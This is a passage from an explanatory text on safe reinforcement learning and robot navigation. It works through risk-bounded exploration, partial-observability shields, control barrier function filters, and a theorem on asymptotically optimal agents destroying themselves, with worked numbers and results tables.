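The agent can be at least C confident that the risk is no higher than Φ, as far as the approximations hold. RCRL permits every action whose Φ is within the risk tolerance.

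Suppose the agent is next to one unsafe square and considers moving away from it. Of the five possible outcomes, one is a slip into that square. Over a single step, the risk is just the probability of that slip. With the weak prior (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), the mean is 1/16 = 0.0625, and the variance is 15/(256 × 17) = 0.0034, so the standard deviation is 0.059. At C = 0.9 the square root of C/(1 − C) is 3, which gives

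$$\Phi=0.0625+3\times0.059\approx0.24.$$

Mitta and colleagues also used a more confident prior, (96, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose means match the true floor. This prior gives a mean of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.0099 and a Φ of about 0.04. Cantelli's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every distribution, and the exact 90% limits for these two beliefs would be about 0.14 and 0.02.

RCRL lowers the required confidence C towards zero as the agent returns to the same state. The table shows the effect on Φ before the agent has collected any data and includes a prior with no information, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

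| Required confidence C | No information | Weak prior | Accurate prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.013 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.010 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the accurate prior passes only in the limit, when Φ has shrunk to the mean, and the weak prior fails even then. To bring the weak prior's mean down to 0.01, the agent would have to take this action in this state another 84 times without slipping into the unsafe square.

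At C = 0 the inequality guarantees nothing, since every statement holds with at least 0% confidence. The agent is then comparing a single estimate with the tolerance, which is the weakness RCRL was meant to correct. By that time it should have enough data for a good estimate. However, C depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action, so the requirement also falls for actions it has never tried there.

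If no action passes, the agent may take only the action with the lowest mean risk, or one of those tied for lowest, regardless of variance. When more than one action is permitted, a separate learner chooses among them. It uses ordinary Q-learning to estimate returns and picks actions with higher estimates more often.

### Crossing the slippery bridge

Mitta and colleagues tested RCRL on another bridge in a grid of 400 squares. On 4% of its moves, the robot slipped in a random direction other than the one it chose. Its observation boundary was two steps, and it also calculated risk over two steps. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, entered an unsafe square or had taken 400 steps. In one version the robot could move in four directions or stay still, and in the other it could also move diagonally. The table gives averages over ten agents.

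| Method and prior | Risk tolerance | Episodes | Crossings, 5 actions | Failures, 5 actions | Crossings, 9 actions | Failures, 9 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL, no information | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| RCRL, no information | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| RCRL, weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| RCRL, weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
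| RCRL, accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| RCRL, accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions, Q-learning failed in about two thirds of its episodes, while the RCRL agents with some prior information failed in at most 6.4% of theirs. Every RCRL agent with a suitable combination of prior and tolerance found a near-optimal route within 150 to 300 episodes. Q-learning found one only about half the time and needed 300 to 1,500 episodes, because an agent that keeps falling early in an episode rarely gets far enough to find the goal.

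Q-learning is a weak baseline because its only safety mechanism is the penalty and it does not use the sensor. The comparison shows that the full method helps, but it doesn't separate the sensor's contribution from that of the prior or the confidence limit. It also doesn't show how much the variance estimate adds, because Mitta and colleagues did not include Cautious RL.

### Why the accurate prior led to more failures

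With five actions and a tolerance of 0.01, the weak prior led to 0.5 failures and the accurate prior to 14.4, even though the weak prior put the chance of a slip at 25% and the true figure was 4%.

The reason is that the accurate prior allowed the agent to walk closer to the unsafe squares. Suppose the agent is two squares from one of them and considers a step towards it. With the accurate prior, the step succeeds with probability 0.96, and the safest move from the new square then has a 0.01 chance of a fatal slip. The two-step risk is 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096, just within the tolerance. With the weak prior, the same calculation gives 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.047, far above the tolerance. Records of the agents' visits fit this explanation. The agent with the accurate prior regularly passed through a square next to an unsafe one, while the agent with the weak prior went one square further along before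 turning.

The agent with the accurate prior therefore stayed within its tolerance. The tolerance applies to each decision, so many risks of just under 1% can add up to failures in 2.9% of episodes, as they did with the shields. The agent with the weak prior was safer because it overestimated the danger.

The designer can get the same safety from an accurate prior by lowering the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.0033, the agent with the accurate prior failed 1.1 times and crossed the bridge 421.3 times, more often than the agent with the weak prior. The lower tolerance also worked when the agent could move diagonally, with 2.2 failures and 430 crossings. But with the weak prior and a tolerance of 0.01, adding diagonal moves cut crossings from 384.6 to 17.6 and raised failures to 14.5. This agent ran out of time in about 468 of the 500 episodes.

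Mitta and colleagues suggested that the tolerance of 0.01 was too low for that version. The prior may explain why. If its counts stayed at 12 for the intended square and 1 for each of the others, having eight wrong outcomes instead of four raises the believed chance of a slip from 25% to 40%, though the true chance was still 4%. Raising the tolerance to 0.33 brought the crossings back up to 444.7 but led to 38.9 failures. The pessimistic prior thus protected the robot in one version of the task but made it too cautious to cross often in the other, so it seems better to build the safety margin into the tolerance.

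None of the three priors underestimated the danger, which would be more worrying than overestimating it. Suppose the robot starts with prior counts of (96, 1, 1, 1, 1) on a floor where it slips 20% of the time, or 5% in each wrong direction. After 100 tries of one action, the expected counts give a mean of 6/200, or 3%, for the slip into the unsafe square, rather than the true 5%, and the robot would have entered that square about five times. It would also have learned nothing about other squares, because RCRL has a separate belief for every action in every square (2,000 beliefs in the five-action version).

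### Stuck at the edge

The agent with no prior information was the only one that did badly with both versions of the bridge at a tolerance of 0.01. With five actions, it crossed fewer than 30 times in its first 500 episodes. Mitta and colleagues extended training to 1,500 episodes, but over half the agents still did not find a near-optimal route.

When this agent first sees an unsafe square nearby, every action fails the test and has the same estimated risk, so it picks one at random. In one run, the agent chose "stay" and did stay in place. In the single-step example, this would change the belief for "stay" from (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and lower its estimated risk from 1/5 to 1/6. "Stay" then had the lowest estimated risk, and because the fallback permits only the safest action, the agent had to choose it again. Each success lowered the estimate further. The agent left that square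 only when it slipped, and it visited the square far more often than any other.

A higher tolerance avoids the trap. At 0.33, some actions pass once the required confidence has fallen far enough. With this tolerance, the agent with no information crossed the bridge 404.3 times in 500 episodes, but it also failed 54.2 times.

A wider fallback might also help. When no action meets the limit, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues permits every action whose safety is within a margin κ of the best one. With κ = 0.05, the other actions would still be permitted after the first "stay", because 1/5 is only 0.033 above 1/6. After a second successful "stay", the gap would be 0.057 and they would no longer be permitted, so the agent would have very little time to try something else.

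### Chased by a ghost

The danger in *Pac-Man* is a moving ghost, so Mitta and colleagues included the ghost's position in the state. The agent's beliefs therefore also cover where the ghost will go. The agent had to collect two pieces of food while one ghost moved towards it 90% of the time and at random otherwise. The agent had an observation boundary of three steps, a tolerance of 0.33 and no prior information.

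| Method | Games | Won | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL, two-step risk | 311 | 234 | 77 |
| RCRL, three-step risk | 275 | 207 | 68 |
| Q-learning with penalty | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The ghost still caught the RCRL player in about a quarter of the games. This rate is almost the same for both versions because training stopped as soon as the agent had won more than 75% of all its games. The versions can still be compared by how quickly they reached that point, and the one that looked three steps ahead got there 36 games sooner.

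Looking further ahead may have helped the player avoid lead-to-fatal states. But Mitta and colleagues pointed out that adding a step raises all the risk estimates, so it may have had the same effect as a lower tolerance. They trained only one agent for each version, so the difference of 36 games could also be due to chance.

### When the agent does not know where it is

RCRL assumes that the robot always knows which square it is on and that its sensor never mistakes an unsafe square for a safe one. Mitta and colleagues noted that a probability could replace the yes-or-no safety label, but they did not test this. Real robots often have to act without knowing their exact position, for example after a wheel has slipped in the dark.

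The usual model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent receives an observation after each action, but several states may produce the same one. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for such agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their method tracks the set of all states the agent could be in, called the belief support. After each action, it finds every state the action could lead to from any state in the set, then removes those that do not fit the new observation.

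Suppose the robot starts at the left end of the middle row in the grid with the pit, and "right" moves it one or two squares, but it cannot detect which. After one move it is in column 2 or 3, and after two moves it is in column 3, 4 or 5. To reach the charger, it must go down in column 5. Columns 2 to 4 are above the pit, so the shield blocks "down" while the robot might be in one of them. After four moves the robot must be in column 5, even if it moved only one square each time, so the shield allows "down". A sensor that detects the wall on the right could save time. If it detects the wall after two moves, that rules out columns 3 and 4, and the robot can go down immediately.

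The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whichever state in the set it is in. This depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are, so the designer does not have to supply probabilities. But the model must include every transition that can happen. It may also include some that never happen if the shield only has to keep the agent away from unsafe states. If the agent must also be able to reach its goal, the model must list the possible transitions exactly. The sensor in this method helps the agent locate itself on a known map, while the sensor in RCRL reveals dangers that the designer did not have to map.

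Carr and colleagues tested the shields in six small grid worlds with traps, limited fuel or moving robots. The table gives results for REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates the policy after complete episodes. The researchers trained it for 5,000 episodes in each world and averaged the number of violations across the six worlds. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
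|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the model listed the transitions of these worlds correctly. The last two rows are more informative. In these tests, Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. An agent that lost its shield suddenly committed many violations because it had never learned to avoid the blocked actions. When the shield was phased out, the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still prevented most of them, and it learned to behave almost as safely on its own. Five violations are still too many if the unsafe state is fatal. Carr and colleagues recommended phasing out the shield when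 it is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

Without the shield, giving the agent the set of possible states helped it learn faster but did not make it safe. The set describes where the agent may be, but the agent still had to learn by trial which actions were dangerous there.

How much the shield helped with learning depended on the world. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. In a world where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield raised the success rate of random actions only from about 1% to 8%. It rarely blocked anything there, and because it ignores probabilities, the moves it did block had only a small chance of ending in a collision. In a third world, where a rover could run out of fuel, the shield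 kept making the rover return to recharge. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while an unshielded one often got there by risking running out of fuel.

### Shields for larger worlds

Tracking sets of states takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible sets. The smallest maze had 37 states, which can form about 137 billion sets. Carr and colleagues avoided listing them all by using a solver for logical formulas. They computed each of their six shields in less than three minutes, including the one for the largest world, which had 5,976 states.

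In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divided the problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze, or fuel tracking and collision avoidance. Each part gets its own shield, and the agent may take an action only if every shield that applies allows it. The model of each part includes the states just across its border, so that its shield also checks moves that leave the part. Because the agent may enter a part from several places, its shield has to start from a larger set of possible states, which can make it more cautious.

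Dividing the problem made the computation much faster in the larger mazes. With 101 states, it took 55 seconds instead of 598. With 401 states, the computation of a single shield did not finish within the time limit, while the divided version took about 27 minutes. In the smallest maze, dividing the problem increased the time from 1 second to 2.

Carr and colleagues reported that the method handles worlds two orders of magnitude larger than earlier approaches, but the computation times they list show a smaller gain. In a task where the agent has to intercept a robot, for example, the largest world with a single shield had 9,690 states, and the largest with a divided shield had 49,235, about five times as many.

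Both versions depend on a model that contains every possible transition and observation. If a faulty sensor gives a reading that the model rules out for the robot's true position, the update removes that position from the set, and the shield no longer protects the robot there. More recent work, such as *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), addresses imperfect perception with models that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact values.

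## How are distance readings turned into limits on movement?

The agents in the last section chose from a short list of actions, such as moves on a grid. A real robot's motors accept any speed or force within a range, and its scanner returns distances in metres instead of labelled squares. Engineers often use a control barrier function to turn these distances into limits on the motor commands. This function of the state, written h(x), is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not. It limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region.

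### A speed limit that depends on distance

At every moment, the control input has to satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from danger h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, and the condition no longer lets it fall at all. The general definition permits other increasing functions of h in place of αh, but according to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), designers often use this linear form in practice.

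Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away. We can set h to the distance minus 0.5 m, which gives 1.5 m. If the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot can approach at up to 1.5 m/s. At a distance of 1 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero. If something pushes the robot to 0.3 m from the wall, h is −0.2 m and the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s or more. Doubling α would raise the limit at 2 m to 3 m/s, so the robot could approach faster and brake later.

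A safety filter applies this condition to whatever the learner proposes. If the proposed input is u_ref, the filter solves

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

which gives the permitted input closest to the proposal. At 2 m from the wall, a proposed 1 m/s passes unchanged and a proposed 2 m/s becomes 1.5. If the learner also wants to move sideways at 1 m/s, the filter leaves that part alone, because moving parallel to the wall does not change the distance.

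In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed this approach with cars in mind. For many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the input, so the filter's task is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve many times per second.

The guarantee requires that, in every state h marks as safe, at least one input within the machine's power satisfies the inequality. A robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the filter will then stay there, provided the filter updates often enough. For example, a robot that held 1.5 m/s for more than a second would run past its margin.

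### When the robot controls its acceleration

The robot in this example could change its speed instantly, but most vehicles can only accelerate or brake. For them, the distance to the wall is not a good enough h, because its rate of change depends on the current speed, which the controller cannot change immediately by choosing an acceleration.

Suppose the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s it needs 2.25 m to stop but has only 1.5 m before the margin, so it is already in a lead-to-fatal state for that margin, even though h is positive. A stricter function also subtracts the stopping distance:

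$$h(d,v)=d-0.5-\frac{v^{2}}{2a},$$

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and a the braking deceleration. At 2 m from the wall, this h is positive only below about 1.22 m/s.

Another solution keeps the simple h and places a condition on its second derivative, which does depend on the acceleration. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Instantaneous Local Control Barrier Function*, used

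$$\ddot h+\alpha_1\dot h+\alpha_2 h\ge 0.$$

With α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 2, the robot may accelerate towards the wall at no more than 2h − 3v. At h = 1.5 and a speed of 0.5 m/s, it may accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². At the same h and a speed of 1.5 m/s, it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. If it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², no input satisfies the condition and the quadratic program has no solution.

Li and colleagues called constructing barrier functions for limited inputs an open problem. They designed theirs as if the robot could accelerate without limit, then adjusted α₁ and α₂ at each step to leave the controller as much choice as possible. Five years later, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, still noted that barrier-function filters can fail to find an input because safety conflicts with actuator limits.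 For linear systems, they derived tests that identify regions where the filter will always have an input available. They also identified conflicts that no setting of the filter's final gain, a constant similar to α, can remove.

Steering causes a related difficulty. *Incremental Composition of Learned Control Barrier Functions in Unknown Environments* (Lutkus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) simulates a car that drives at constant speed and can only turn. Turning the wheel changes the car's heading at once but its distance to a wall only later, so an h based on distance alone gives the filter no basis for correcting the steering. In the simulation, the car left the safe region under such an h even with no limit on how sharply it could turn.

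### Fitting a curve to the visible boundary

So far, the wall's position has been known. A robot without a map has to construct h from the readings of its laser scanner, which measures the distance to the first surface in each of many directions.

Li and colleagues did this from scratch at each step. Their method first sorts the laser points into clusters, so that points from separate obstacles do not end up in the same group. It then fits a polynomial curve y = F(x) to each cluster and sets

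$$h(x,y)=y-F(x).$$

The function h is zero on the curve and positive on the robot's side of it. The fit gives less weight to outlying points, so a few bad readings do not bend the curve far. Each cluster adds one condition to the filter. The robot discards the curves after each step, so it needs little memory and never builds a map. Li and colleagues also tried accumulating data into a fuller description of each obstacle, but found that this took more computation and did not clearly improve collision avoidance.

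Li and colleagues required the scanner's range to be at least twice the stopping distance from top speed (v²/a), so that the robot could still brake if the filter failed. In simulation, the robot reached its target through a field of obstacles and through a maze. These tests showed single routes and did not measure collision rates over many runs. The robot could also accelerate at up to 20 m/s² along each axis, about twice the acceleration of gravity, so the results show little about a robot with weak brakes. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their robot could get stuck because it reacts only to what is nearby. In a dead end, every permitted move might take it further from the goal.

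A fitted curve also extends beyond the points it was fitted to. A parabola fitted to the visible front of a round pillar, for example, is not a reliable guide to the shape of the far side. This matters little if the robot replaces the curve a tenth of a second later, but it is a serious problem if the robot keeps old curves and relies on them when it returns.

### Joining local functions as exploration proceeds

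Lutkus and colleagues wanted to keep the old functions, so that the region known to be safe would grow as the robot explored. The robot takes a scan, learns a local function h₁ for the area around it, drives to the edge of the region where h₁ is positive, and scans again to learn h₂. It combines the results by taking the largest value at each point:

$$H(x)=\max\{h_1(x),h_2(x),\dots,h_k(x)\}.$$

A state counts as safe if any local function marks it as safe. This is reasonable only if every local function is negative (unsafe) wherever it has no data. Otherwise, a single false positive from an old scan would make a state count as safe even if every other function correctly marked it as unsafe.

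The functions the group used in earlier work did produce false positives. They were sums of cosine waves, weighted to fit the data. Cosine waves don't fade with distance, so a sum that is correctly positive in a scanned room and negative at its walls can become positive again in a room the robot has never entered.

Lutkus and colleagues replaced the waves with bumps that are exactly zero beyond a fixed radius, and subtracted a small constant b from their sum. One of their bumps has the height

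$$\phi(r)=\frac{(1-r)^4(1+4r)}{20}$$

at distance r from its centre, for r up to 1, and is zero beyond that. Suppose a local function consists of this bump multiplied by 20, with b = 0.1. Its value is 0.9 at the centre, falls to zero at a distance of about 0.58, and is −0.1 everywhere from a distance of 1 outwards. The function therefore marks all unscanned territory as unsafe. To guarantee this, any bump with a positive weight must have its centre at least one radius inside the area that the data cover.

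A scan also doesn't show which headings and speeds are safe at each position. Lutkus and colleagues calculated this separately for each scanned area, using the vehicle's known dynamics to find the combinations of position, heading and speed from which it could still avoid every obstacle. They treated everything beyond the scan as an obstacle.

Lutkus and colleagues tested the method on the constant-speed car and on a second simulated vehicle, each in a walled space with obstacles in the middle. Both explored without leaving the safe region. For the second vehicle, learning four local functions took 5.2 seconds in total, whereas learning one function from all the data took 14.9 seconds. Joining the four functions also let the vehicle get closer to an obstacle. But the proof assumes that the obstacles never move and that each local function is valid throughout its area. The bumps sometimes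 changed too steeply for the mathematical test to confirm the second assumption, so the proof does not always apply to the learned functions.

### A learned function on a flying robot

In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) moved most of the computation to before the flight by training a neural network in simulation on 10,000 scans of random obstacle layouts. The network computes h from 32 distance readings, spaced evenly around the robot, and a position and velocity relative to the place where the robot took the scan. The training labels treated everything more than 4 m away as an obstacle. The robot's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², so it can stop within 4 m from a speed of up to 4 m/s.

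The filter needs the rate at which h changes, and h now depends on the readings as well as the robot's motion. Nobody can calculate how the readings will change in an unknown place. For instance, a reading can jump from 1 m to 4 m as the robot passes the edge of a pillar. Harms and colleagues avoided the calculation by having the filter treat each scan as a fixed picture of the surroundings and track the robot's movement within it. When a new scan arrives, the filter switches to it only if the robot's current state is safe according to that scan. Otherwise, it keeps using the old scan for a short time and estimates the robot's position from its velocity.

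This switching provably keeps the robot safe if the network gives a valid barrier function for every possible scan. The trained network came close to this in tests on 1,000 new scans with 256 random states each. It wrongly gave a positive value in 0.084% of the checks on obstacle states, and the condition on the rate of change failed in 1.133% of checks. The filter always returns a command because it can relax its condition, at a high penalty, when no input satisfies it.

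The table gives the share of simulated flights that avoided a collision despite these imperfections. In each flight, the robot started at one end of a 20-by-10-metre enclosure with randomly placed pillars, and a simple controller commanded full acceleration towards them for 10 seconds. Without the filter, the robot would have crashed every time.

| Scanner noise | Control delay | 3 pillars | 5 pillars | 10 pillars |
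|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| 2 cm | None | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 2 cm | 0.1 s | 95.0% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

Noise in the distance readings slightly reduced crashes because the software keeps the shortest reading in each direction, so random errors make obstacles appear closer. Crashes were also less frequent with more pillars, perhaps because the robot had less room to build up speed. In the worst case, when commands took effect a tenth of a second late, one flight in 20 ended in a collision.

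The same network then ran on a real multirotor without further training. In a corridor, the robot received a constant command to accelerate forwards. The filter steered it around obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a person tried to fly the robot into tree trunks and foliage, and the robot avoided them. These two experiments show that the method can work outside simulation, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate. The filter covers only horizontal movement.

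### Learning the barrier and the task together

None of the controllers that Harms and colleagues tested learned during flight. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, an agent that starts with no knowledge of its dynamics, its reward or the location of the obstacles. It learns all three from experience and a 36-beam laser scanner with a range of 5 m.

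At each step, the software picks sample states near the robot. It labels a state unsafe if the robot's body would overlap any laser point there, and safe otherwise. A neural network learns h from these labels, with twice as much weight on the unsafe ones. The robot can therefore learn that a place is dangerous without going there. Other networks learn to predict the next state and the reward, and how uncertain each prediction is.

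To choose an action, PECTS simulates many sequences of 25 or 40 actions, which cover 0.5 or 0.8 seconds. Time advances in steps here, so the barrier condition takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}[h(s_{k+1})]\ge 0.95\,h(s_k).$$

On average, h may fall by at most 5% per step. With 50 steps per second, this corresponds to an α of about 2.5. The planner estimates the expected value cautiously, with a lower estimate when the prediction is more uncertain. It replaces the unsafe parts of an action sequence with safe parts of others, picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward and carries out its first action. If five attempts produce no safe sequence, the planner ignores the reward and tries only to increase the safety margin.

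Kaypak and colleagues compared PECTS with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CUP, three methods that learn from rewards and are designed to keep an expected cost below a limit. A fourth baseline, PETS+SC, plans with a learned model much as PECTS does. PETS+SC trains a classifier on the same scanner labels and subtracts 1,000 points for each state classified as unsafe. PECTS and PETS+SC trained for 500 episodes, and the other three methods trained for 5,000.

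The researchers simulated three robots: a unicycle, a car, and a robot controlled by acceleration. For each robot and task, they trained five policies per method and tested each policy on the same 200 episodes. In the first task, the robot had to get past obstacles to a randomly chosen goal. The cells show the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded, then the share with a safety violation.

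| Method | Unicycle | Car | Acceleration-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 99.9% / 0% | 98.0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| PETS+SC | 90.8% / 0% | 77.4% / 0% | 99.5% / 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.8% / 5.5% | 3.4% / 15.2% | 99.3% / 13.6% |
| CPO | 44.2% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 0.5% | 100% / 1.6% |
| CUP | 84.1% / 9.0% | 4.5% / 17.4% | 98.0% / 18.6% |

In the second task, the robot earned reward for driving fast along a circle that extended past walls on two sides. For this task, each cell shows the average reward per episode, followed by the share of episodes with a violation.

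| Method | Unicycle | Car | Acceleration-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECTS | 1,195 / 0% | 1,154 / 0% | 1,107 / 0% |
| PETS+SC | 1,275 / 0% | 1,239 / 10.5% | 1,149 / 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,234 / 2.1% | 1,262 / 6.0% | 1,270 / 0% |
| CPO | 528 / 5.3% | 266 / 0% | 289 / 0.1% |
| CUP | 1,137 / 23.4% | 1,267 / 14.7% | 1,240 / 20.0% |

PECTS was the only method with no violations in any of the six combinations. PETS+SC is the most informative comparison because it uses the same labels and also plans ahead. It had violations in only one combination, the car on the circle, so most of the safety seems to come from the labels and the planning. The barrier function helped most clearly in the goal task, where PECTS succeeded far more often with the car. On the circle, PECTS drove more cautiously than necessary, since other methods earned more reward without violations for both the unicycle and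 the acceleration-controlled robot.

The tables describe finished policies, and Kaypak and colleagues did not report how many collisions occurred during the 500 training episodes. They reported that early in training the planner often found no safe sequence and had to switch to recovery. This became rarer as training continued and did not happen in the final tests.

Their upper bounds on the probability of leaving the safe region are also of modest use. In an example with the car, an existing bound stayed close to 100% throughout the episode, which made it uninformative. A new bound was close to zero over 25 steps (half a second), but over 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the car was near a wall. Both calculations used the true distribution of the random disturbances, which a real robot would not know.

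For the acceleration-controlled robot, the labels also had to account for stopping distance, so the labelling software enlarged the robot's body in proportion to the square of its speed towards each laser point. The right enlargement depends on how hard the robot can brake, so the designer has to supply some of the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn. Kaypak and colleagues listed this need for a more complex sensor as a limitation and left tests on real robots to future work.

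### When safe space stops being safe

The methods of Lutkus and Harms rely on old scans staying accurate, which may not hold when obstacles move. For example, the robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² has just enough room to stop before its margin when it is driving at 1.22 m/s towards a wall 2 m away. If a person steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead, the robot will hit them because it needs 1.5 m to stop, even though it obeyed its barrier function the whole time.

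In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) model a robot that rebuilds its set of safe states after every sensor update. Newly observed free space can enlarge the set. The set can also lose space that the robot had already judged safe, either because the sensor detects a new obstacle or because something blocks its view of a previously visible area. A plan that is safe under the current set may therefore have no safe continuation after the next update.

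Their filter prepares for this with a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, reversing or swerving in various directions. At each step, it simulates every fallback a few seconds ahead and records the lowest value of h along the way. It discards any fallback whose lowest value is not positive or for which no input meets the barrier condition. Each remaining fallback defines a set of permitted inputs. The filter picks the fallback with the largest set, then finds the input in that set closest to the original command. If no fallback passes, the robot follows the one with the largest margin, without a safety guarantee.

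In one simulation, a delivery robot shared narrow hospital corridors with 50 people and two or three stretchers. The stretchers filled the corridor and moved at 3.0 m/s, slightly faster than the robot's limit of 2.85 m/s. The robot couldn't stop in the corridor or outrun them, so it had to wait in a side room. The table gives the results for 100 test cases.

| Filter | Fallbacks | Reached goal | Collided or found no input | Ran out of time |
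|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Library CBF | Library | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Same, but choosing the smallest change | Library | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| gatekeeper | Retrace route | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The comparison with gatekeeper, the earlier backup method, is uneven because its only fallback was to send the robot back the way it came. The second row is more informative because that filter had the same library of fallbacks. It chose whichever one required the smallest immediate change to the robot's command. Kim and colleagues suggested that these minimal corrections left the robot with fewer options by keeping it on its route until it was too late to turn off.

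Giving the filter more escape directions to fall back on also helped. In a simulated warehouse with 45 moving obstacles that the quadrotor could detect only within sensor range, the filter failed in 8 of 100 trials with four escape directions and in none with 64. The competing filters failed in 68 to 85 of 100 trials.

These limits depend on what the robot perceives. Kim and colleagues assume that the perceived safe set already allows for sensor errors, and they state that their analysis applies only if that set is valid. If a scanner's beams pass through a closed glass door, the filter will calculate limits as if the door were open. The hardware experiments did not test perception. A wheeled robot drove among three walking people whose positions came from a motion-capture system in the laboratory, and a quadrotor flew among moving virtual obstacles.

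## What happens when a danger can be learned only by running into it?

A robot whose scanner misses a glass door may still have a map that shows the door. In the hardest case, neither the map nor the scanner reveals the danger. Suppose a robot has to explore a room with 100 floor tiles. One is a thin panel over a lift shaft and will give way under the robot's weight. The building plan leaves the panel out, so the robot's prior knowledge doesn't cover it. The scanner measures a level floor, so proximal sensing doesn't help. The panel also looks and sounds like every other tile, so the robot has no reason to treat one step differently from another.

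After the robot has tried k of the tiles, the probability that it has fallen is k/100, whatever order it chooses. If it stops after 10 tiles, it has a 90% chance of surviving but leaves 90% of the room unexplored. If it tries every tile, it is certain to fall. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a better algorithm cannot improve these odds.

### How much a clean record proves

Some dangers do not cause harm every time. If the panel holds on most crossings, the robot can build up a record of safe ones. At a risk of 1% per crossing, it would get through 300 independent crossings with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So, as with the self-driving car's trips, the robot needs about 300 safe crossings, with no failures, to put a 95% upper limit of 1% on the risk per crossing. It needs about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

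If the true risk per crossing is just below the 1% limit, the robot still has about a 95% chance of falling during the next 300 crossings. Collecting the record is just as dangerous, since about 95 out of 100 robots at that risk would fall before they finished. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If every crossing lengthens a crack in the panel, 300 safe crossings make the next one more dangerous.

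### Why an agent that has to try everything destroys itself

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that an agent is doomed in a dangerous environment if it meets a modest-sounding performance goal called asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer could simulate. The weak version requires this only on average over time. Both are easier to achieve than low regret because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, even if it is already trapped.

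Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment never resets. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, though the environment may occasionally give the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose every recurring opportunity to do so.

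To illustrate the proof, suppose a robot regularly passes an open lift shaft but never drives in. A second environment is identical except that driving into the shaft leads to maximal reward forever. Because the robot never drives in, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it could get maximal reward by driving in whenever it passes the shaft. Its expected reward instead stays below the maximum because of the No Heaven Assumption, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. A robot that is asymptotically optimal in every environment therefore has to drive in at least once.

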